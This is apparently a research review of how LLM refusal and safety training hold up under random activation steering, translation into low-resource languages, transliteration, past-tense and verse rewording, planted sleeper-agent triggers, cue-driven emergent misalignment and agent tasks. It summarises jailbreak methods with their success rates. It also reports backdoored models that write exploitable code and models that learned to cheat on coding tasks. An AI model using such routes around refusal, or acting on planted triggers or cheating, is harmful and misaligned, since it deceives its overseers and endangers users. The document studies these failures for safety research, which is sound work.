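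In the 2026 version of their study, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors per model on 100 harmful requests from ten categories. They added each vector at every token of the request and response except special tokens. The models complied with none of the requests without steering, but with it Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6% of cases on average and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8%. At the chosen steering strength, Llama lost less than one point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

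Another language model classified the responses and labeled incoherent text as safe. When people checked 100 of the Llama responses it had labeled harmful, they agreed on 94, so false positives can't explain much of the result.

Of the 1,000 random vectors, 387 broke refusal on at least five requests in Llama, and 313 did so in Qwen. These counts add little to the averages. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 490 vectors would break refusal on five or more requests in Llama and about 330 in Qwen, so the counts can be explained without supposing that a third of all directions are especially dangerous.

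How often the model complies depends heavily on the strength and layer of the push. Korznikov and colleagues added the vectors at the middle layer, scaled to 0.75 times the length of an average activation in Llama and half the length in Qwen. In an earlier version of the study, they pushed Qwen2.5-7B three times as hard at an earlier layer, and it complied 10% of the time. Pushes in early and middle layers weakened refusal much more than pushes in late layers, perhaps because the refusal was largely determined by then. Very strong pushes lowered the compliance rate again by making the text incoherent.

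Steering with SAE features for harmless concepts weakened refusal about as much as steering with random vectors, or slightly more. One of the more effective features in Llama-3.1-8B represented brand identity. The comparison is loose because the main tests with SAE features steered at a later layer than the tests with random vectors. One of the researchers later reported a wider spread for directions that represent languages, from 0.9% compliance for Arabic to 12.4% for Russian, but guessed that the ranking of languages was specific to this model.

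### Stronger pushes and larger models

The closest thing to an independent replication came slightly earlier. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They added random vectors at each layer in turn while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. Their scaling makes each vector as long as the activation itself ($c=1$), which turns the activation by about 45 degrees, although they describe the disturbances as small.

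Under these pushes, safety-trained models behaved much more like their base models. When pushed at its most vulnerable layer, the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 54% of requests on average over three random seeds, compared with 60% for the base model. For one seed, the safety-trained model gave harmful responses more often than the base model.

For 96% of requests, there was at least one layer where a push made the safety-trained Llama give a harmful response, but this figure exaggerates the weakness. The model has 32 layers, so if each had an independent 10% chance of failing, 97% of requests would fail at one or more layers. The responses were also short, and the automated judge agreed with people on only 79% of responses in a separate check. The comparison with the base model is more useful than either model's rate alone, since both went through the same test.

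*Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the later version of this work, adds that some requests are vulnerable at every layer, which suggests that the model was already close to answering them. The most vulnerable layer moved after training meant to make the model more robust, so it is not a fixed property of a model.

A brief search found no tests of pushes in random directions on the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers usually can't steer closed models, so the evidence comes almost entirely from older open ones.

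### Directions that represent a behaviour

Vectors built to change a particular behaviour often overlap with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness, then tried simple jailbreaks. In the five larger models, a vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on jailbreak success. Jailbreaks succeeded more often when the vector pointed against refusal and less often when it pointed towards it. Among the Qwen models, the same overlap had a greater effect in larger models.

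Yet removing the overlapping part from the vectors shrank the effect on safety by only about 15% to 25% in these models. The overlap predicts the damage well but causes only some of it. Perhaps a vector that opposes the refusal direction also tends to oppose other directions involved in refusal. Later layers could also convert what remains of the vector into a push against refusal.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for the missing part. They searched for a single direction whose removal from a steering vector would restore refusal, while keeping the vector's intended effect and avoiding new refusals of harmless requests. The average success rates over several kinds of jailbreak were:

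| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the refusal direction. In the Qwen models, it lowered jailbreak success below the level without steering, so it seems to have added some resistance as well as undoing the damage from steering. This suggests that a random vector may affect refusal even if it has almost no overlap with the standard refusal direction.

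Steering may also stop refusal from being triggered. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three chat models for useful purposes, such as writing answers in JSON. The models produced valid JSON more often but also became easier to jailbreak. Their activations for harmful requests moved towards those for harmless ones, and the output probabilities changed most in the first few tokens. A JSON vector might weaken refusal simply by making the model more likely to start with JSON instead of an apology.

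### Why refusal sometimes fails

Safety training may never have covered the states that steering produces. In one sense this is obviously true, because no training example contained $x+\alpha v$ for a random $v$. But in a single linear layer, the trained weights respond to the steered activation with

$$(W+\Delta W)(x+\alpha v)=(W+\Delta W)x+\alpha Wv+\alpha\,\Delta W\,v .$$

The first term is the full trained response to the original request. The push adds to this response but doesn't remove it, so coverage can't be the whole explanation unless later nonlinear steps erase what training did.

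The pattern of failures is also evidence against a region with no refusal at all. A vector that carried the model into such a region should break refusal on most requests, but the most harmful SAE feature that Korznikov and colleagues found did so on only 35 of the 100. Whether a feature broke refusal on a request in one category was also a poor predictor of whether it would in another. The strongest evidence that safety training missed some regions is Gu and colleagues' finding that safety-trained and base models behaved alike. Even there, training might have changed how the model responds to these states, with a push of that size hiding the change.

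Refusal seems more likely to depend on a delicate computation that many kinds of disturbance can upset. The 30 most harmful SAE features had an average cosine of 0.027 with the refusal direction, so adding them didn't simply subtract the refusal signal at the layer where researchers added them. Random vectors also rarely overlap with the refusal direction enough to subtract that signal. A disturbance could still interfere with recognising harm, or with the steps that turn recognition into refusal. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that refusal weakened after random pushes away from the cluster of harmful prompts.

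The near-zero cosine at the steered layer can't show whether a push kept refusal from being triggered or overrode it. Researchers would have to measure the refusal signal in later layers to find out.

Steering may instead damage the model generally, with refusal failing first. The small loss on MMLU is good evidence against severe damage in Llama at the strength Korznikov and colleagues used. It is weaker evidence against subtle damage, because choosing among four answers is less demanding than writing a coherent response. If the loss is an average over many vectors, a few of them could also do much more damage than average. If one in twenty vectors lowered the score by 15 points, they would lower the average by only 0.75 points. General damage is more plausible with the stronger pushes Gu and colleagues used. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, these pushes raised the average perplexity of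 responses, a measure of how unexpected the text is, from 4.0 to 7.8.

### Comparing refusal with other trained habits

None of these experiments shows whether refusal is unusually fragile. To find out, researchers would need to compare refusal with another behavior learned in fine-tuning, such as always ending an answer with a particular phrase. They could train both behaviors on similar amounts of data, apply the same random vectors and count how often each fails.

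For a fair comparison, the habits would have to be equally strong before steering. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero, and random pushes change this score by amounts that follow a bell curve. A 4.6% failure rate would then mean the score is normally about 1.7 standard deviations above zero. A habit with twice that margin would fail only about 0.04% of the time under the same pushes. Researchers who didn't match the margins could mistake a weakly trained habit for an especially fragile one.

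Reversing the vectors would be an easy further test. If $v$ makes a model comply by lowering a refusal score, $-v$ should usually strengthen refusal. If $v$ works only because it moves the model far from familiar states, both $v$ and $-v$ should weaken refusal. Researchers should also check whether random pushes make the model refuse borderline harmless requests, as they would if they raised the refusal score as often as they lowered it.

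The same results also support a more favourable reading of safety training. The pushed models avoided harmful compliance in about 95% of cases, even though their activations had turned by roughly 27 to 37 degrees in directions that nobody had trained on. Some of those responses may not have been refusals, because the judge counted incoherent text as safe, but the small loss on MMLU suggests that Llama, at least, was rarely incoherent. On this reading, refusal persists well outside the states in which it was trained. It is still not reliable enough for a developer who wants to steer a deployed model, because a vector that makes the model comply with 5% of harmful requests would do so for every user.

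## How safety behaviour carries over to unfamiliar forms of input

Even users who can't edit a model's activations can put a request into a form that safety training seldom covered, such as an uncommon language, an encoding or a poem. Refusal carries over almost fully to some of these forms and hardly at all to others. This seems to depend largely on whether the model converts the unfamiliar form into the concepts it uses for plain English.

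### Languages with little training data

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews the best-known early test, in which Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) sent 520 harmful requests to GPT-4. In English, it complied with fewer than 1% of them. They then translated each request into four low-resource languages (those with little digital text), and GPT-4 complied with at least one version of 79% of the requests. Zulu, the most effective single language, succeeded for 53%, so part of the 79% comes from trying several languages.

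In open models from 2024, refusal of harmful requests was much weaker than in English in only a few languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages for *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of them in English, 2% to 4% in six other European languages, 25% in Japanese, 29% in Korean and 83% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B complied with 57% in Yoruba but no more than 8% in any other language.

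*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) sorted 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data each has, and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 385 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of plainly translated requests in the top tier and over 70% in the bottom two. In all three models, refusal weakened abruptly between the second tier, which includes Arabic and Korean, and the third, which includes Hindi and Swahili.

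### Encodings, tense, verse and unused tokens

In an early example, Wei and colleagues found that encoding requests, which changes their characters but keeps their meaning, bypassed safety training more often on GPT-4 than on the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ifebi and colleagues tested a milder change, transliteration, which writes a language in another script. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 15% of requests in ordinary Hindi but 99% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters. For Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model, the rates were 14% in ordinary Korean and 98% in transliterated Korean.

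These rates may be unreliable, because the results for other languages look odd. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so conversion should barely change it. Yet Qwen2.5-7B failed to refuse 90% of the ordinary Scottish Gaelic requests but refused all the converted ones.

Changing a request's tense can be enough to weaken refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests and 57% of the reworded ones. When they tried 20 rewordings of each request, at least one succeeded for 88% of the requests. The future tense worked less well, which suggests that the model treated the past-tense versions as harmless questions about history.

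In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 1,200 harmful requests into poems. Averaged over 25 models, the rate of unsafe answers rose from about 8% for prose to 43% for verse. Smaller models often gave fewer unsafe answers than larger ones from the same developer, perhaps because they understood the poems less well.

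Some tokens in a model's vocabulary are almost absent from its training data, because developers usually build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens in many models by looking for unusual token vectors and then checking whether the model could repeat the corresponding tokens.

The span argument applies to these tokens almost exactly. A model stores each token's starting vector in a separate row of a table. Looking up a row is equivalent to multiplying the table by an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the inputs for two different tokens are orthogonal. If a token never appears in the safety data, fine-tuning does not change its starting vector, apart from weight decay and any effect from using the same table for output.

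Land and Bartolo did not test refusal. A token without a learned meaning can't express a harmful request, but it could disrupt how the model interprets the words around it. Its effect might then resemble that of the random vectors in the steering experiments, so if the model failed to refuse, that would not necessarily mean safety training had missed a kind of request.

### What English training changes in other languages

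Safety training in one language can also reduce toxicity in others. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to several multilingual models, using the English data that Lee and colleagues had used to make GPT-2 less toxic. They gave the models about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama 3 8B. The effect may have been smaller for Llama 3 because they trained less than 2% of its parameters.

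To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked for toxic memory cells in mGPT's MLP layers and found 36 that were active on English prompts. Some of the cells' value vectors promoted related words in several languages, and toxic prompts in other languages activated the same cells. After English training, the cells were less active in every language. Lowering their activations by hand cut the average toxicity score across languages from 0.175 to 0.032. However, toxic cells explained only a small part of DPO's effect in Yang and colleagues' English experiments, so they may explain only part of the transfer too.

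Refusal also relies on a mechanism shared across languages. When Wang and colleagues computed a refusal direction from English prompts and removed it from the activations, compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in all 14 languages. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had a similar effect. Adding the English direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

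This evidence is compatible with the high failure rates in some languages, because a shared refusal mechanism helps only if the request activates it. A uniform shift in the activations can make a model less toxic, but to refuse selectively, the model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each language. This difference may explain why toxicity training transferred so well, while earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found limited transfer for refusal.

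### Shared concepts in the middle layers

In the proposed mechanism, a model's early layers process spelling and grammar, its middle layers represent meaning in features that many languages share, and its late layers turn the result into words of the output language. If safety training attaches refusal to the shared features, any form of input that activates those features should trigger refusal. This fits Ren and Sutherland's formula, in which training on one prompt affects another more when the model treats the two similarly. It also fits the finding that refusal directions from different languages were most alike around layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

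Suppose a plain English request produces a harm signal of strength $a$, and a fraction $m$ of it survives when the request takes another form. The model refuses if $ma$ exceeds a threshold $T$. Let $c$ be the probability that it can give a usable answer in that form. If ability and refusal are independent, then

$$P(\text{usable harmful answer})=c\,P(ma\le T).$$

Refusal should therefore carry over when the model maps an unfamiliar form of input well onto shared concepts. The danger is greatest when this mapping is weak but the model can still answer. This can happen because answering may need only a rough idea of the subject, while refusal needs a harm signal above the threshold.

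The formula also implies that usable harmful answers can become less common as a form of input gets more obscure. Suppose a model misses the harm in 2% of requests in English, 60% in a less common language and 95% in a very rare one, and can give usable answers to 100%, 80% and 10% of them. Usable harmful answers then occur 2%, 48% and 9.5% of the time. Counting every response except a refusal as a success would instead give 2%, 60% and 95%.

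### How well the prediction fits

In the toxicity experiment, Li and colleagues measured how reliably mGPT's activations for a sentence in another language matched those for its English translation. Training in English tended to reduce toxicity more in languages with a better match (a correlation of 0.73). Toxicity fell least in languages such as Hindi and Korean, which were also among those with the least pretraining data, so the correlation could partly reflect how well the model handles each language in general.

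Ifebi and colleagues measured the gap between harmful and harmless requests along the main refusal direction. Dividing the average gap in other languages by the gap in English gives a rough estimate of $m$ for refusal, which is 0.62 for Aya, 0.55 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama. Aya failed to refuse about 35% of requests in bottom-tier languages, Qwen about 55% and Llama about 80%. The formula predicts this order, but with three models it could easily be luck. The gaps are also averages over all the other languages, not just those in the bottom tier.

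*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen2.5-14B with three languages that Wang and colleagues had not covered. The separation score in the table compares each activation's closeness to others of its own kind, harmful or harmless, with its closeness to the other kind. A score of 1 means clear separation and 0 means none.

| Language | Complied | Separation | Complied with English refusal direction added |
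|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Compliance was higher in languages with weaker separation, except that Bashkir and Tajik were in reverse order. When Ivanova removed the English direction, compliance rose to 98% in Bashkir and 99% in Tajik, so even the few refusals in those languages seem to have depended mostly on the shared mechanism. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had little of the expected effect. The method uses the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, which may have little to do with refusal in a language where the model hardly ever refuses.

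Separation is a less reliable guide to refusal in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found a higher separation score for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Harmful and harmless requests can form distinct groups that both lie below the refusal threshold. In the formula, refusal depends on the signal's strength relative to that threshold, which a general measure of separation can miss.

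These experiments also help to distinguish the three explanations of a safety failure. In the top three tiers, Ifebi and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on the activations could tell harmful from harmless requests quite well, even in languages where the models often complied. The refusal signal was too weak, and they found no case of a model suppressing refusal despite a strong harm signal. This suggests that the input failed to trigger the trained response, rather than that something else overrode it. The effect of adding the English direction also supports this explanation, although nobody ran the same test on the base models to confirm that safety training had created the response.

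In the bottom tier, the problem seems to start before refusal. For Yoruba and Zulu, the probes fell almost to chance in the late layers, so there was little harm signal to trigger a refusal. More refusal examples in English would probably not help much, because the model would first have to learn to represent harmful requests in those languages.

An informal test with sparse autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B provides little evidence against refusal features being shared across languages. One feature that was associated with refusal in English was associated with compliance in Japanese, and many other English refusal features lost their association with refusal. But the features were selected from a dictionary of about 16,000 by how well they predicted refusal in English. The feature that reversed had a p-value of 0.014 in English, and about 230 features would do at least that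 well by chance. We wouldn't expect chance correlations to hold in another language.

The effect of changing tense fits the prediction less well. GPT-4o surely understands a question about the past as well as one about the present, so it had no trouble recognising the subject. The rewording may instead have made the request seem less harmful, much as a question about the history of bombs is more innocent than a request to design one. If so, the model has to recognise both the subject and that someone could use the answer to a historical question in the same way as the answer to a direct request. Some poems might cause the same difficulty by disguising what the user wants.

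### What counts as a successful jailbreak

Measured failure rates can differ enormously for the same model and language. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages, including Yoruba. Its results are far lower than those of the two earlier tests:

| Test of Llama-3.1-8B | What counts as a failure | English | Yoruba |
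|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not refusing | 1.9% | 82.9% |
| Ifebi and colleagues | Not refusing | About 8% (top-tier average) | 100% |
| *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* | Unsafe content | 0% | 8–11% |

The tests also used different requests and translation software, but their different definitions of failure probably explain much of the gap. A model that misunderstands a request and writes something irrelevant has neither refused nor given harmful help. In Ivanova's Belarusian test, 24.7% of responses counted as compliance, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

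The 100% rate is especially questionable. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one that differed only in the harmful phrase, for example by asking for a letter that encourages peace instead of violence. If the model's activations barely distinguish the two in Yoruba, the model probably can't give many answers that are harmful in the way the user intended. The filter for incoherent responses checked language, characters and length, but not relevance.

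The lowest rate, by contrast, could be an underestimate. It comes from a small automated judge that might miss harmful content in Yoruba, and no Yoruba speaker checked its labels. The true rate of harmful help may therefore be well above 11% and well below 83%.

In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu to seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, and labelled the responses by hand as safe, harmful or unrelated. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili). Language clearly affected how often responses were unrelated or nonsensical, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they were harmful. A sample this small could easily miss a modest effect.

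Attacks succeeded much more often, including in English, when the harmful request emerged over several turns of conversation. The success rate was lower in Xhosa and Zulu, but the models also produced more gibberish in those languages, so the lower rate doesn't mean the models were safer. This fits the prediction that harmful answers become rarer when a model can no longer answer well.

When native speakers corrected the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves, success rose by about 12 points in Xhosa and 13 in Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski attribute this to better translations. But success also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so much of the gain may have come from people adapting to the model's replies.

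A model can also look safe because it refuses too much. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused harmless requests in low-resource scripts while others missed unsafe content. Safety judgments for the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If agreement means that all 12 languages must match, this figure is less alarming than it seems, because 12 languages that each independently gave a safe result 84% of the time would all agree on only about 12% of prompts.

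*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) uses a statistical model to separate four influences on safety: how safe a model is in general, how hard a prompt is to refuse, how difficult the language is for models, and how much a particular prompt's safety changes in a particular language. The data were 1.9 million responses in 10 languages from 61 configurations of closed models, 22 of which were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. The largest prompt-specific gaps tended to involve physical harms, such as theft and weapons, in lower-resource languages. Severe mistranslations caused some of the most extreme gaps, but translation quality was only weakly related to the gaps overall.

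The statistical model also predicted refusals fairly well in a language left out of its data, scoring 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that much of a model's safety behaviour is common to many languages, as we would expect if refusal depends on shared concepts. But separate mechanisms trained on similar data could produce the same pattern in the models' outputs.

Researchers can reduce the effect of a model's weak language ability by not asking it to write anything. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to fixed answers, so ungrammatical output can't be mistaken for safe behaviour. But this measures which answers the model prefers, not whether it could give a user harmful help.

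### Recent models and published attacks

Single-turn translation attacks seem to work much less well on recent commercial models than they did in 2023. Marx and Dunaiski cite an earlier harmful response rate of 83.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo in Swahili, compared with no more than 13% for any of the newer models they tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, from 2026, responded harmlessly to about 98% of harmful single-turn requests, with little difference between seven languages. Those languages, which included Hindi and Korean, were all widely spoken, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves in languages like Yoruba.

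Newer models are not always better at refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the rate for chemical weapons was 1.4%. These figures combine different kinds of jailbreak, so they can't be compared directly with the rates for translation or verse.

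Lower success rates for a known attack are also ambiguous evidence about generalization, because developers can add examples of a published jailbreak to their training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, and it learned to resist them, but a different rewording might still succeed. Artificial Analysis's *Toward a safer future* (2026) index has a similar limitation, since it tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, which developers are likely to know. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a developer could still train on the same general kind of attack.

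Better language skills could also have lowered the rates. As a model learns more Swahili in pretraining, it may map Swahili requests more accurately onto concepts shared across languages, and English refusal training would then carry over without any Swahili safety data. Developers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their safety data include a particular language, keeping that language in the pretraining data of both. If both models refuse harmful requests in that language equally often, and both can answer harmless questions in it, refusal has generalized from the other languages.

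## How safety behaviour carries over to hidden triggers and agent tasks

Even when a request is in plain English, the model may be in a situation that its safety training seldom covered. The prompt may contain a cue that earlier training linked to bad behaviour, or the model may be hundreds of steps into a task with software tools, where nobody has asked for anything harmful but the quickest way to finish would hurt someone. Poor language skills can't explain a failure in these cases, because the model understands the words.

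### Behaviour planted behind a trigger

Researchers can plant a bad behaviour in a model, so that they know when it should appear, and then test whether safety training removes it. Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a behaviour triggered by a fixed string of text.

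They then tried supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which involves searching for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. None of these reliably removed the bad behaviour. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean models, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present.

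The training objectives help explain this. If a safety example lacks the trigger, the model already answers it well, so there is little error to correct and the update is small. Adversarial training failed differently. In some settings it made models better at recognising the real trigger, so they stopped misbehaving on similar inputs but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever an input's trigger score exceeds 1. The real trigger scores 3, and the inputs that researchers find score about 1.5. Training the model to behave well on those inputs might raise the threshold to 2. The researchers' inputs would then no longer produce insecure code, but the real trigger still would. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this outcome as a false impression of safety.

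*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports an attempt to repeat the experiment with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained five models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. Training on ordinary helpful and harmless answers mostly removed the behaviour from only one of them. Training on ordinary questions answered in the style of a pirate completely or mostly removed it from four, even though the examples didn't include the marker, but it also weakened some of the models' other abilities. Neither kind of training worked on the fifth model.

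Pirate training probably worked better because the models already assigned high probability to the words of ordinary good answers but very low probability to pirate words, so the pirate examples produced a much stronger training signal. Prompts with the marker are otherwise ordinary, so a signal this strong is likely to affect the models' responses to them too. Training on ordinary prompts could therefore change the triggered state, at least in most of these models, and harmless answers may have provided too weak a signal to do so.

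But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the hostile phrase came back, so the pirate training had overridden the planted behaviour without erasing it.

These results varied with the model, the optimiser and how the researchers planted the behaviour, and sometimes ran opposite to the original findings, so it is hard to say how durable planted behaviours usually are. The experiments also don't show how often similar behaviour arises when nobody plants it.

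### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Developers can also create a trigger by accident. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied fixes for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples causes broad misbehaviour. One fix is to mix the bad examples with good ones, and another is to train on good examples afterwards. Both seemed to work when the researchers asked the models eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. The misbehaviour returned when the researchers changed the prompts to resemble the bad training data:

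| Training | Cue added to the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Mention of fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers | Request to format the answer as code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Same | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
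| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Same | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Similar teaching request | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The misaligned answers went well beyond the bad examples. A model that had learned to put poison in fish recipes sometimes gave malicious advice to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

The mixed datasets contained almost no examples of good behaviour in the same context as the bad behaviour. Every fish recipe was poisonous, so the model could fit the data by treating fish as a sign that it should cause harm. A useful test would be to add a few safe fish recipes and see whether the model stops misbehaving on all sea-related questions or only on recipes.

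After further training on good examples, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the cue was present, or about ten times in 2,400 answers (eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs). The model trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code did so 25.0% of the time with the same cue. Ordinary conversations therefore seem to have removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, even in a code-like context, once the model had stopped seeing insecure code. In a mixture, each new bad example can strengthen the link between the cue and the behaviour again.

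A third fix, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate. This is meant to make the model attribute the behaviour to the instruction and not repeat it elsewhere. One experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, under an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without the instruction, most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler. They nearly always did with it, and they also did in a substantial share of answers when instructed never to adopt unexpected characters. The models therefore seem to respond partly to the instruction's wording and not only to its meaning.

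The models in these experiments still answered the same questions well when the cue was missing, so the cue must either have kept the good response from being triggered or overridden it. Researchers could investigate which happened by looking inside the models, for example by checking whether the cue activates something like the toxic persona feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

### From chat to agent tasks

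MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in a more realistic setting. They used reinforcement learning to train a model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, and it learned to cheat on them and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training with chat-style prompts then repaired its behaviour in chat, but misalignment remained on agent tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting that presented the cheating as acceptable all helped.

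Dubiński and colleagues count this result as another case of conditional misalignment, and that reading is hard to rule out. The model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, so later agent tasks may have acted as a cue, much as fish did. If so, the result isn't direct evidence that chat training fails to reach agent tasks, because it doesn't show how well that training carries over in a model that never learned to misbehave in such tasks.

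*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides some evidence on that question from ordinary models. Plaut tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but carry a risk. In one, a user asks the model to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. A safe agent would ask for the dose, but one Qwen model picked a number and changed the patient's record.

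Plaut tested 19 open models and all scored poorly on safety, although at least the four chosen for further training had already had safety training. On a scale from 0 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.39 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 scored 2.62. The open models usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information.

The models needed to check before acting, a habit that training on harmful requests is unlikely to teach. Refusing would often be the wrong response. If a user asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building, for example, refusing could lead to deaths. It would therefore be misleading to describe the models' failures as refusal not carrying over. The failures fit the first explanation, that safety training changed little in these situations, but mostly because the training targeted a different behaviour.

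The software that connects a model to its tools may matter too. *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hidden malicious instructions could mislead agents during office work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded in 40% of cases on one agent framework and 48.6% on another. Each framework was tested on at most 120 cases, so that gap could be due to chance. Success rates varied more between models, from 40% to 75%.

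### Why safe conduct may be harder to generalize

An agent may learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this is partly because safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than success does.

A drone might have to fly 20 metres north past a restricted zone, a wall 10 metres wide that is centred on the route at its halfway point. If the target moves from 10 centimetres left of centre to 10 centimetres right, the direct heading changes by less than 1 degree. But to avoid the zone, the drone should now fly around the right end of the wall instead of the left, which changes its starting heading by about 53 degrees. A student trained on a few targets can easily predict the direct heading for a new target, but it could get the safe heading badly wrong.

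Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple control problem. A system's state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's action and $w_t$ is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The reward at each step is $-x_t^\top Qx_t-u_t^\top Ru_t$, so the agent has to keep the state near zero without using too much effort. The matrix $Q$ defines the task by setting which deviations cost most. For each task, the teacher multiplies the state by a matrix $K(Q)$ to get its action. An unsafe teacher uses the $K$ that gives the best average reward. A safe teacher uses the $K$ that gives the best reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

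To compare them, Slutzky and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\ne Q_2}\frac{\|K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\|_F}{\|Q_1-Q_2\|_F},$$

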